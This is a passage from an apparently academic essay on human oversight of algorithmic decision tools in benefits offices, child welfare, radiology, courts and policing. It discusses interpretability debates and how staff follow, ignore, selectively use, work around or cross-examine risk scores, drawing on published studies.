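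*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can improve people's working understanding of a black box and help doctors justify their decisions. Rudin's logical point does not rule this out, since an approximation can be useful to someone who knows that it is one. But a caseworker who gives a claimant the approximation as the reason for a refusal may be telling them something false.

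### The case for relying on evidence

The philosopher Alex John London rejects any general requirement that medical AI be interpretable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium has been a standard mood stabiliser for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. The justification for prescribing these drugs is the evidence that they work. Relying on a plausible theory can even harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that preferring a less accurate model because it is simpler endangers patients, unless there is good reason to expect a benefit that makes up for it.

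London would use a black-box system only for the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, compare it with people doing the same task, and reassess it as conditions change.

A well-known neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true of the hospital data because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who needed intensive care would have been dangerous. The researchers responded by preferring a more transparent model whose weights they could adjust. London would instead establish which question the data can support and use the model only for that.

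A benefits model trained on past decisions could mislead people because it predicts what caseworkers decided, not who was entitled to the money. If it matches 97% of past decisions, it will also have reproduced many of the past mistakes.

The comparison with medicines also has limits in a benefits office. Researchers in a drug trial follow the patients and record who recovers. The office seldom finds out that it wrongly refused someone unless that person appeals, so the evidence London's argument depends on may not exist until the office pays to collect it. The office also owes a refused claimant reasons, and a claimant who knows that the model is right 97% of the time still cannot tell whether their case is among the other 3%.

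Critics of London add that accuracy in tests does not guarantee better results in practice, partly because doctors may ignore a system they cannot understand. This is a good reason to test the doctors and the system together, but it does not refute London, who also wants trials that measure the effect on patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explainability. If the same holds for benefits decisions, it matters a great deal whether the caseworker or the system really makes them.

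### People are opaque too

London also points out that doctors' judgements come from the neural networks in their heads, which nobody else can inspect. Other writers add that people are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. If caseworkers cannot say for certain why they refused a claim, it seems unfair to demand a better explanation of a model's decision.

The way tribunals review caseworkers' decisions is a good reply to anyone who demands the full computation. A tribunal doesn't need to know what happened in the caseworker's brain. It asks for reasons, which it can compare with the file and the law even if they were not what moved the caseworker at the time. Giving reasons also commits caseworkers to treating similar claims alike. A caseworker who refuses one claim because of unexplained income will have to explain why they paid another just like it. Caseworkers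 can also consider facts for which the form has no box, which a scoring model cannot do. Ten caseworkers will tend to make different mistakes, whereas a single model repeats the same one on every similar claim.

Language models can read a letter about unusual circumstances, change their answer and generate reasons that a tribunal could check. But a tribunal cannot hold a model to those reasons, so someone in the office has to take responsibility for them, and that person cannot honestly do so without checking them first.

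Explaining how a decision was reached is different from justifying it. A caseworker can justify refusing a claim from the file and the benefit rules without knowing how the model reached the same result. This works only if the caseworker actually decided on those grounds. If the caseworker would have paid the claim without the model's label, the justification leaves out what changed the decision.

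### Five things a person might know

Each side of the debate focuses on a different kind of knowledge about a system. London's argument is about error rates and the conditions in which a system works, Busuioc is most concerned with the reasons for individual decisions, and Rudin wants people to be able to see the whole computation. In the benefits office, these kinds of knowledge are useful to different people.

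| What the person knows | What it lets someone do | Caseworker | Head of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's purpose and inputs | Override a case because of a fact the system never received | Needs it | Needs it, mainly the purpose |
| Error rates by group | Suspend the system for a group, or direct checks to it | Finds it useful | Needs it |
| The conditions in which the system fails | Override the affected cases, or suspend the system until someone fixes it | Needs it | Needs it |
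| The reasons for one output | Explain the decision to the person affected, and find wrong data | Needs it if the output influenced the decision | Needs it for complaints and appeals |
| The full computation | Correct the model | Does not need it | Needs access to someone who can make corrections |

The last two columns differ mostly because the caseworker corrects single outputs, while the head of service acts on figures from many cases. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call the first real-time oversight and the second systemic oversight. They add a third type, compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. A small office may leave this to the head of service too.

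**Purpose and inputs.** A claimant might send in a hospital letter that explains a four-month gap in work. If the caseworker knows that the model uses months in work but never receives letters, the letter may be a good reason to override a "refuse". If the model already has a field for illness, the caseworker might be counting the same fact twice. To tell these cases apart, the caseworker needs only a list of inputs, which the provider can supply for a neural network as easily as for a simple model. Judging how much difference the letter should make is harder without the weights, which gives Rudin's readable models an advantage. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14(4) of the AI Act does not mention the system's inputs, although understanding them can be as important as interpreting the output. The head of service mainly needs to know what the provider built the model to predict, since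 a model that predicts past decisions may be the wrong one to buy.

**Error rates by group.** Suppose the model is wrong about one in eight of the office's 800 self-employed claimants and one in 50 of the other 9,200. That is 100 errors in the smaller group and 184 in the larger, so the model is right about 97% of the time overall. A head of service who sees only the overall figure has little reason to act, but with both rates they could have caseworkers decide the self-employed claims without the model, which is worth doing if the caseworkers get fewer than one in eight wrong. The head of service should also ask for wrong refusals and wrong payments separately, because the total could be low even if nearly all the errors are wrong refusals.

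A caseworker can use the same rates to choose which claims to check, but not to decide those claims. Seven in eight of the labels on self-employed claims are correct, so overriding them all would increase the number of errors from 100 to 700.

People who check AI outputs seem to want some understanding of how the system works. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 answers to test questions. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about approaches such as using the system's strengths and weaknesses to look for undeserved marks, and they asked for more insight into its capabilities and how it reached its decisions. The study was qualitative and looked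 at what people wanted, so it does not show that this information would have helped them catch more errors.

People can anticipate a system's errors if they know the conditions in which it fails, whereas error rates only describe past claims. Rudin describes a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of machine, not anything about the patient's body. A model like that can perform well until a hospital buys new machines.

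In the benefits office, the savings limit might rise in April while the model still reflects the old one. A caseworker who knows this can override a "refuse" for a claimant whose savings fall between the two limits and who is otherwise eligible. The head of service can suspend the model for all such claims before April, which is safer than relying on every caseworker to remember.

Knowing the reasons for a single output can help a caseworker find a data error, such as when the model refused a claim because of "no income for five months" but the file contains recent payslips. The claimant also needs to know the reasons if the model's label was the deciding factor, though with a complex model the office may only be able to approximate them.

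One popular kind of explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the result, such as a slightly lower savings balance. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that this approach does not deal with facts outside the database. The head of service needs such reasons only when a complaint or an appeal arrives, but by then it may be too late to reconstruct them, so the office should have the provider record each output and the model version that produced it.

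**The full computation.** To correct a system that follows written rules, someone has to read the code and find the faulty rule. With a statistical model, it helps to see how the factors combine. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results let the team correct the data and discover false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The provider of a large neural network usually corrects it by retraining it and testing it again. The head of service can leave all this to specialists, as long as the contract obliges the provider to investigate and fix errors.

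### When the knowledge is missing

The tracing condition sets a reasonable minimum for the head of service, who should understand the model's capabilities and likely effects. They can do so by knowing its purpose, its error rates by group and the conditions in which it fails, even if its computation remains opaque. Without that knowledge, they have accepted responsibility for a system whose effects they cannot foresee, and a course on how neural networks work would not change that.

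If nobody has measured the model's error rates, the head of service can keep it away from live claims until someone has. If the model is reliable but cannot supply reasons, the office could show caseworkers its "pay" labels and hide its "refuse" labels. Caseworkers would then decide the unlabelled claims from the file. They would soon work out what a missing label means, but they would have to find their own grounds for every refusal. The office would still have to watch for wrong payments.

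## How frontline staff use the outputs they are given

Researchers studying frontline staff find that some read the system's output, weigh it against the facts of the case and then decide, as oversight procedures usually assume. Others follow the output with little thought, ignore it, use it when it suits them, or change what they enter to get the output they want. An organisation should find out what its own staff do before it defines the oversight role, because each habit needs a different remedy. For example, warnings about automation bias do not help caseworkers who never look at the model's label.

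### Explaining away the score

Many child welfare offices in the US now give staff a risk score to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed whether to investigate 207 reports. The county recorded the meetings soon after it introduced the scores, apparently before the pandemic moved the meetings online.

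The tool rates a child's risk of being removed from home within two years on a scale of 1 to 20. It uses a regression model with 460 factors from past records and no information from the current report. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. Teams that could see it had instructions to discuss the report first, then look up the score and consider it in their final decision.

Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded the rest. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the predicted share of children removed at each score, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20, but the teams never discussed these percentages. They had to decide whether to investigate, and nobody had told them above what score they should do so. In *Better Together?*, a field experiment with a similar tool, Grimon and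 Mills (2025) likewise report that when a referral involved several children, workers noticed the highest score most.

When the score agreed with the team's view, caseworkers said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question such a score. When the score disagreed, caseworkers looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering the report. They reasoned that it gave too much weight to a family's history, overreacted to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, or lacked context that they had. One team decided not to investigate a case of suspected neglect with a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the score missed the nuances of parenting, since the child had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

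Caseworkers were right that the tool did not use the current report, so it could not account for an injury described there. But they also attributed high scores to parents' criminal records, which the tool did not use either. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials, but someone in the room could usually explain what a score meant. A list of the tool's inputs on the wall would have let them quickly check some of their explanations.

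A more serious weakness was that caseworkers checked only the scores they disagreed with, so they could not catch mistakes they shared with the tool. Such mistakes are particularly likely at the benefits office, because its model learned from past decisions.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had decided not to investigate and then saw a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other). They also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but only some of the 207 reports went to teams with access to the tool, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. In the larger trial that the transcripts came from, caseworkers who saw scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

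*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports that scores influenced staff more in Northampton County than in Douglas County. It describes a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. In both counties, staff responded mainly to high scores. The Northampton supervisors may have responded more because they had the score from the start, whereas the Douglas County teams had already reached a view. However, the counties also differed in who was deciding and what they had to decide.

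Risk-scoring tools appear to have a small average effect across many offices. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting these tools reduced confirmations of maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%. This average can hide differences between offices where staff follow the score closely and offices where they ignore it.

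### Cross-examining a result that comes without reasons

Professionals can make good use of an output without knowing how the system produced it, as some radiologists at a US teaching hospital did. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a ten-month study there that began in January 2019. The researchers observed for more than 500 hours, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and studied 40 radiologists in three departments. One department looked for lung cancer, another looked for breast cancer, and the third assessed children's bone age, which shows whether a child is growing normally.

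Each department had a neural-network tool that gave results without reasons. The radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the result, which differed from theirs in most cases. Radiologists in all three departments found this frustrating, but only the lung radiologists regularly used the results.

When the tool marked a spot that a lung radiologist had passed over, the radiologist zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and compared the area with earlier scans. One radiologist did this for three marked spots, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call these habits "AI interrogation practices". The radiologists never learned why the tool had marked a spot, but they could examine it and judge for themselves whether it was a nodule. A benefits caseworker can similarly check a "refuse" label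 against the payslips and bank statements, provided the file contains them.

The breast radiologists usually glanced at the areas the tool had marked and dismissed them. Each radiologist assessed over 100 patients on a typical day, spending less than three minutes on each, and the tool flagged many spots that they considered harmless. They could not make much use of a scan with no flags either. One explained that if a radiologist was worried about an area, the tool's failure to flag it would not justify cancelling a biopsy.

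The radiologists in the bone-age department had only one X-ray of the child's hand and a textbook with a standard image for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which was more precise than their own method allowed. When they disagreed with it, they looked at the same two images again and rarely changed their minds.

Attitudes to AI do not explain the difference, because all three departments were positive about new technology. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists were more likely to question the results when the tool could reduce their uncertainty, when they had time, and when they had rich evidence to compare them with. Three departments in one well-resourced hospital are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. The study also did not establish whether the lung radiologists' diagnoses became more accurate.

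Later evidence on radiologists is mixed. The radiologists misled by wrong suggestions in the 2023 mammogram experiment were evidently not dismissing the system's output. The hospital's radiologists had already committed to a judgement, which may have made them harder to sway. In July 2025 the researchers Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar argued for separating the work of AI systems from that of radiologists. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar thinks the profession is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

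### Ignoring a system when there is no penalty

Staff often ignore a system if they can do so without consequences. The sociologist Angèle Christin observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, and began studying four criminal courts in 2015, three in the US and one in France. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), managers in both fields liked to call their organisations data-driven. Yet journalists in some newsrooms avoided the software that counted their readers, and many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores available to them. Some court staff doubted the scores because private companies had produced them.

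In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2020) compared a criminal court with a large urban police department. Police officers and court staff both feared that the tools would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely. Both groups dragged their feet and obscured data. But the police were under more direct pressure to use the tools, while the court staff could ignore them without consequences. Brayne and Christin attribute this difference to the police department's stricter hierarchy and closer supervision. Managers who apply such pressure may see recorded use of the tool rise while staff shift to obscuring data, which is harder to detect.

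Staff may ignore even a system that is easy to understand. In July 2020 courts in Pennsylvania began using a sentencing tool that adds up points for facts such as age and previous convictions. A defendant under 21 gets five points and one over 49 gets none, and the total runs from 0 to 18. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 judges, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. The commission's own initial analysis had found no effect on sentencing.

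Even judges who strongly supported risk assessment criticised this tool, so distrust of algorithms was not the main reason. Years of public opposition had led the commission to remove the tool's most controversial features, including the display of the score. For a low- or high-risk defendant, judges saw only the words "Additional Information", a prompt to consider ordering a background report. For everyone else, they saw "NA". Counties already had their own customs about when to order these reports, and the commission had trouble informing judges about the tool. Rudin's case for readable models is therefore incomplete as advice to an organisation, which must also make sure the output helps staff with a decision they actually face.

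### Selective use and fear of blame

Judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial were more inclined to use scores, but not consistently. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts between July 2022 and July 2023 and spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of those courts. The hearings typically lasted about five minutes. One judge described arriving in a hurry, opening the defendant's file and going straight to the score. Another found only very high or very low scores useful, much like the caseworkers in Douglas County.

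Time pressure made some judges rely on the algorithm's score, but it seems to have made breast radiologists ignore the AI result. This is probably because the score saved judges from reading the file, whereas radiologists had already read the mammogram, so the AI result was one more thing to check. To predict what busy staff will do, an organisation should ask whether using the output makes a case quicker or slower to finish.

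Judges also disregarded scores they thought were too high or too low for the seriousness of the charge. One dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score was based on a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a low-scoring defendant who had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

Fear of blame mainly pushed judges towards detention. If a judge releases someone who then hurts another person, the case may make the news, but detaining someone unnecessarily did not seem to bring comparable public criticism. A score gave judges some protection from blame. They cited it when it supported their decision, and otherwise said they were deciding "despite" it. One admitted using the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed.

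A written reason that mentions the score is therefore weak evidence that the score affected the decision. The head of service should be wary of such evidence in the benefits office too. If caseworkers must explain every payment that goes against a "refuse" label but never a refusal, they can avoid trouble by refusing. Their notes would cite the model whether or not they found it convincing.

Selective use can make decisions more or less fair. Pruss cites research from Kentucky in which judges disregarded recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases. By contrast, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that child abuse hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, made decisions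 with smaller racial disparities than the tool's scores alone would have produced.

Interviews with these screeners help explain how they reduced the racial disparity. A research summary by GroupLens (2022) describes one who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and who considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. A screener could reduce the disparity this way without thinking about race. The screeners' discretion was also limited. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which examines decisions made when a fault caused the tool to display wrong scores, reports that the county's guidelines strongly encouraged investigation of the highest-scoring cases.

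The Kentucky judges and the Allegheny screeners both overrode their tools, so counting overrides would not have shown how the two groups differed. An organisation has to know which cases its staff override and compare how staff treat similar people.

### Working around a compulsory system

Staff who have to use a system whose results they consider unworkable may change the inputs. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports on an agency where caseworkers had to use several algorithms. One of them, CANS, rated a child's mental health needs and affected how much foster parents received. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the two-year study, caseworkers often manipulated the scores to increase the pay because good foster homes were scarce.

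Caseworkers did use CANS, but a study that measured only use would have missed that they inflated some scores. Teaching them more about the algorithm would not have stopped this, since they evidently knew which answers raised the score. The agency would have had to pay foster parents more or separate their pay from the rating. Until then, its records would exaggerate some children's needs, and any model trained on those records would reproduce the exaggeration.

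In the benefits office, a caseworker who thinks the model is unfair to people with irregular work might enter a claimant's average monthly income instead of the actual figures. The model then returns "pay" and the caseworker approves it. The claimant may well deserve the money, but the office's records now show the model and the caseworker in agreement, so the head of service can't learn from them that something is wrong.

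### Observing what staff do

A low override rate can mean that staff agree with the algorithm or that they defer to it, so counting overrides is not enough. Suppose caseworkers override the benefits model on 1% of claims. They may have agreed with the other 99% of its labels from the start, or they may have disagreed with 10% of the labels and given way nine times out of ten. To find out which, the office can have caseworkers record a provisional decision on a sample of claims before they see the label, then compare it with their final decision.

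This method can change the behaviour it measures, because people may defend a decision they have already written down, as the Douglas County caseworkers did. The office might then underestimate the label's usual influence. It can avoid this problem by hiding the label on a random tenth of claims while still recording what it would have been. If caseworkers refuse about the same share of claims marked "refuse" whether or not they see the label, the label is probably having little effect. With 2,000 claims marked "refuse" a year, about 200 would have hidden labels, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

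Neither comparison shows why caseworkers behave as they do, and some habits leave very little trace in the figures.

| What staff do | Conditions that encourage it | What ordinary records show | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the output | Too little time to read the file, or pressure from managers | Few overrides | Provisional decisions that change to match the output |
| Ignore it | No consequences, or an output that does not help with the decision | Overrides wherever staff happen to disagree | Similar decisions when the output is hidden |
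| Use it selectively | Fear of blame, or scores that seem clear only at the extremes | Reasons that cite the output mainly when it agrees | Comparison of how staff treat similar cases |
| Work around it | Compulsory use with results that staff consider unworkable | Full compliance | Comparison of the data entered with the original documents |
| Cross-examine it | Time, real uncertainty and other evidence to consult | Both overrides and agreements | Watching which evidence staff open after they see the output |

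Observation is slow, but a modest amount can reveal a lot. An observer could sit with each caseworker for a morning, or record team discussions, and note when caseworkers look at the label, what they open next and what they say if they disagree. Timing each stage also helps. In Douglas County, a report took about 12 minutes on average, but some took one minute and others 40. A very short review may just mean the case was easy, so the observer needs to see the file too.

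Interviews alone would miss much of how staff use these outputs. All the radiologists at the hospital clicked to display the AI results, so they could truthfully have said that they used the tool, even in the departments where it hardly affected a diagnosis. The Douglas County caseworkers had plausible explanations for surprising scores, some based on records the tool never received. People who agree to an interview may also be unusual. Pruss approached 86 judges and thinks the 17% who took part were probably more familiar with risk assessment than most.

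Still, some things come out only in conversation. Nobody watching a hearing could have known that a judge was citing the score as cover for an unpopular decision. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* dealt with this by observing meetings first and then interviewing 20 regular attendees about particular frustrations seen there. The benefits office could do the same with a few recent claims, since "Why did you open the bank statements on this one?" is likely to get a more useful answer than "How do you use the model?"

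Caseworkers may behave differently when they know someone is watching. Those in Douglas County remarked on being observed, although their relaxed small talk persuaded Eiermann and colleagues that they were not censoring themselves much. Caseworkers would probably be more careful in front of their own manager, especially since fear of surveillance was one reason for resistance in the police department and the court. The office should therefore choose an observer from outside the caseworkers' chain of command and promise not to use the observer's notes for discipline.

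One round of observation will not be enough. Esthappan cites research showing that Kentucky judges' use of a risk tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when official support for it waned. The Douglas County recordings also come from the tool's early days, and the county has since updated it. A change in the kind of system could matter even more. The caseworkers' best reason for dismissing a score was that the tool had not read the report. That reason would not apply to a language model that had read it, so caseworkers might find the model's answers harder to reject.

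## Who in the organisation understands the algorithm

In Douglas County, someone in the room could usually tell the other caseworkers what a score meant. Many organisations come to depend on such a person, known as a knowledge broker, who interprets a system's outputs for colleagues who cannot, either as an official duty or because they happen to be good with the software. The accountable person needs knowledge from brokers, but also from the developers who built the system, the caseworkers who use it and the lawyers who know the rules behind it. Some of that knowledge is lost each time one group hands work to another.

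### Choices that developers make alone

An organisation can lose knowledge of how an algorithm works before anyone uses the system. Geirbo and Røste (2023), in *Talking About Algorithms*, interviewed five people, including developers, product managers and caseworkers, about a project at the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV). NAV was automating part of its work on a benefit for parents who stay at home with sick children, after applications rose sharply during the pandemic.

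The system follows written rules. It collects information from public registers, checks requirements such as the applicant's age, and stops at set points for a caseworker to act. To build it, programmers without legal training had to turn the National Insurance Act into code. They found rules that cancelled each other out and people the rules did not seem to fit. One developer wondered how to calculate a 20% loss of income for someone who had no job.

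A caseworker who found such a gap could use discretion in that one case, but a programmer's solution applies to every similar applicant. Geirbo and Røste warn that programmers may settle important legal questions this way without realising it or leaving a trace for an auditor. NAV's programmers did discuss the law with product managers, caseworkers and the ministry, and writing the code exposed inconsistencies that had gone unnoticed.

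The caseworkers knew the benefit well but not the software. The project team drew decision trees to show them where the program would reject an applicant, and used terms familiar from their work. Some caseworkers joined the project, and the rest could post questions and problems on a digital platform. Soon after the launch, it became clear that caseworkers needed a way to correct applicants' mistakes on the forms, so NAV added one. Decision trees suit a system of written rules but would be much less helpful for a model that weighs dozens of factors at once.

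Developers of machine-learning systems may try to do without experts in the field where the system will be used. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) reports on a two-year study of a team building a hiring system for a large international organisation. The developers wanted the model to learn from data independently of the hiring experts, but they also needed it to be relevant to hiring. They ended up alternating between excluding and including the experts' knowledge. If someone later asks why such a model uses a particular fact about applicants, the organisation may need both the developers and the experts to answer.

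Managers often leave developers to decide what a system should do and how good it has to be. Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, interviewed 21 people who work on data and algorithms for the Dutch police. Many had no experience of operational police work. One said that the people requesting a system found it very hard to explain what they wanted, so developers suggested a few possibilities and usually got a yes. In most cases, the police also had no agreed standard for accuracy. One developer worked with a dashboard that turned green when a system was accurate enough. A manager who saw only the green light would not know that, as the developer admitted, data scientists "just kinda make up" such standards.

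Developers may also keep their doubts to themselves. *Legitimating Illegitimate Practices*, based on 20 months of observation at a financial technology company, describes data analysts who defended practices they considered illegitimate. The analysts depended on their colleagues and wanted to promote the use of numbers in the company. An accountable person who asks analysts in that position whether a model is sound may get a more confident answer than the analysts would give each other.

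Eighteen police developers told Fest and colleagues how they judged their work, and 15 of them considered users' satisfaction the most important factor. This is a reasonable measure if the users know what they are using, but the managers at one Dutch police station did not.

### How intelligence officers replaced the predictions

The Dutch police built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to predict where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes were most likely, so that managers could decide where to send patrols. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes how one station in a large city used it. The fieldwork ran from October 2016 to April 2019 and included 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews. Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva also published the study as a journal article, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is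 King*.

CAS divides the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres. Like the Allegheny tool, it uses logistic regression. Its 47 predictive variables include average house prices, the number of one-parent households and the time since the last burglary. A map for each four-hour period shows higher-risk squares in darker colours. The police left out data about individuals to prevent profiling.

The data scientists who built CAS worked in a different building and rarely spoke to police managers. The managers did not want to use the map themselves, and one told a colleague, "You lost me at http." The job of interpreting the predictions therefore went to the station's intelligence officers, a department of about 15 people. They had previously looked things up in police databases for others, a low-status job that required no knowledge of technology or police work. Evaluators from the police academy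 proposed that the officers adjust the predictions to local changes, add useful information and explain why CAS predicted a crime. The data scientists thought the officers could do this with the map and access to police databases, without any technical understanding.

At first the officers were what Waardenburg calls "messengers". Every week they went through 168 menu selections, covering each period of the week for four types of crime, and typed the predictions into a document. They had no idea why CAS made these predictions, but one officer assumed that the managers probably knew. The managers found the documents too long and vague to use.

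The officers then tried to become "interpreters". They wanted the reason for each prediction because it affected what the police should do. If CAS had marked an area because of past burglaries, patrols might help, but if it had marked the area because the residents were wealthy, it might be better to advise them to improve their locks. One officer said that even the top three reasons would be useful. The data scientists gave them a list of all the variables, but it did not show which ones mattered for a particular square.

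The data scientists maintained that the mathematics was probably beyond human reasoning. This is hard to accept for a logistic regression, because multiplying a variable's weight by the difference between a square's value and the average shows roughly how much that variable raised or lowered the predicted risk. The three largest contributions would have been close to what the officers wanted, although they would have been an imperfect guide because many of the variables overlap and none of them necessarily causes crime. Waardenburg describes the boundary between the officers and the model as impassable, and attributes the model's opacity to the amount of data, the number of predictions and its automatic weekly rebuilding. The distance between the officers and the developers seems at least as important.

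The officers learned more by reading police reports, and worked out a likely reason why CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning. People who had been out all day could only report that a burglary happened between, say, 8:00 and 18:00, and CAS seemed to count the start of that period as the time of the crime. When the officers suggested a different calculation, the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven method. When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries in an area closed to cars, the lead developer answered that it really was a parking area.

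They had more success with the police. They went through predictions with patrol officers and offered managers different versions, and learned that managers wanted a few specific recommendations. They cut the weekly document from an average of 28 time periods to five, and from 56 locations to two. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglaries in an area that had had none the week before. They also added details about the housing and, with the managers' encouragement, the names of possible suspects, even though the police had kept information about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling.

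Managers were pleased, and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, which won the station a national award. Managers gave CAS much of the credit, although the fall could have had other causes, such as burglars moving into cybercrime.

But the officers were losing faith in CAS. They asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool that stored and sorted police reports and took account of the whole period in which a crime might have happened. The tool could only describe past crimes, but the officers could see how it worked. They began to base their recommendations on this tool and their own judgement. If they used CAS at all, it was to confirm what they already thought. Waardenburg calls them "curators" at this stage, because they chose what the managers saw.

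The intelligence officers did not tell the managers that they were replacing the predictions. The head of the intelligence department thought managers needed a clear recommendation and should not have to deal with the tools behind it. The managers, who often checked their phones during the presentations, did not ask how the recommendations were made. Eventually the officers fitted each recommendation on a single slide, with no source. Managers usually followed the advice, and one still praised CAS for giving direction to police work. Waardenburg closely observed only this station, but at meetings with colleagues from around the country, intelligence officers agreed that they needed to replace the predictions.

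### Answering for a prediction that nobody used

If a resident had complained about constant patrols in their street, a police manager could have replied in good faith that a statistical model had identified the area, when the real reason for the patrols was an intelligence officer's interpretation of police reports. Auditors examining CAS in response to the complaint could have checked its data, accuracy and bias without learning why the patrols were there.

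The managers followed a person's judgement with little checking, partly because they thought it came from an algorithm. This mistake is almost the reverse of automation bias. One aim of CAS was to replace gut feeling with data. Yet Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman (2018) found in *Hotspots and Blind Spots* that police officers increasingly believed that algorithmic decisions were objective while coming to depend on the intelligence officers' largely subjective recommendations.

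Counting how often managers overrode CAS would not have revealed the problem, because the intelligence officers had already replaced its predictions, leaving the managers none to override.

The replacement may have improved policing. The intelligence officers had found what looked like a fault in how CAS timed burglaries, they used more sources than CAS did, and they could explain their reasoning. But Waardenburg did not compare the accuracy of the two methods, and burglaries fell while the officers were still presenting edited CAS predictions. The officers also had a personal reason to prefer their own method, since it had made them the managers' partners instead of their assistants.

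Waardenburg recommends setting clear limits on what brokers may do and monitoring them closely, and warns that unguided access to data can lead them to trust their own interpretations over the algorithm. But restricting that access would make problems harder to find, since the officers discovered the one with burglary times by reading the reports. An organisation could instead let brokers disagree with the system freely but require every recommendation to state whether it is the system's output, an edited version of it or the broker's own view, so that the accountable person at least knows which of these they are answering for.

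Such labels matter even more if brokers use language models. The intelligence officers gave up on CAS partly because they had no reasons to pass on to the managers. A broker today could pass on fluent but unfounded reasons from a language model.

### Who gains and loses influence

At the police station, the intelligence officers gained influence at the expense of the data scientists, and neither the data scientists nor the managers were aware of it. The officers benefited from hiding their doubts about the algorithm because they controlled what the managers saw.

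A similar tactic failed for sales staff. *Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) reports that they pretended to go along with a new technology while avoiding real change, and that the people introducing it emphasised its good side. Each group's behaviour reinforced the other's, until sales were based on model predictions instead of the staff's knowledge of their customers. In an earlier conference paper, apparently about the same company, Pachidi, Berends and colleagues describe tensions at a telecommunications firm between analysts, who worked from data, and account managers, who relied on personal relationships with customers. According to Waardenburg and colleagues, the conflict ended in layoffs among the account managers.

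The account managers pretended to comply, so their apparent willingness to use the new technology was a misleading basis for judging it. The pretence also made it harder for them to point out any customers they knew the model had misjudged.

At NAV, programmers gained some of the discretion that caseworkers had exercised. Some caseworkers whom everybody used to ask for advice now had to ask newer colleagues who had mastered the system. But product managers took part in discussions about how to turn the law into code, so they had a better chance than the Dutch police managers of learning where the software did not match the rules.

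The hiring experts also regained a say in a system that was meant to work without them. Van den Broek and colleagues conclude that machine learning and expert knowledge depend on each other. Organisations can benefit from this only if they still employ their experts when the developers discover that they need them.

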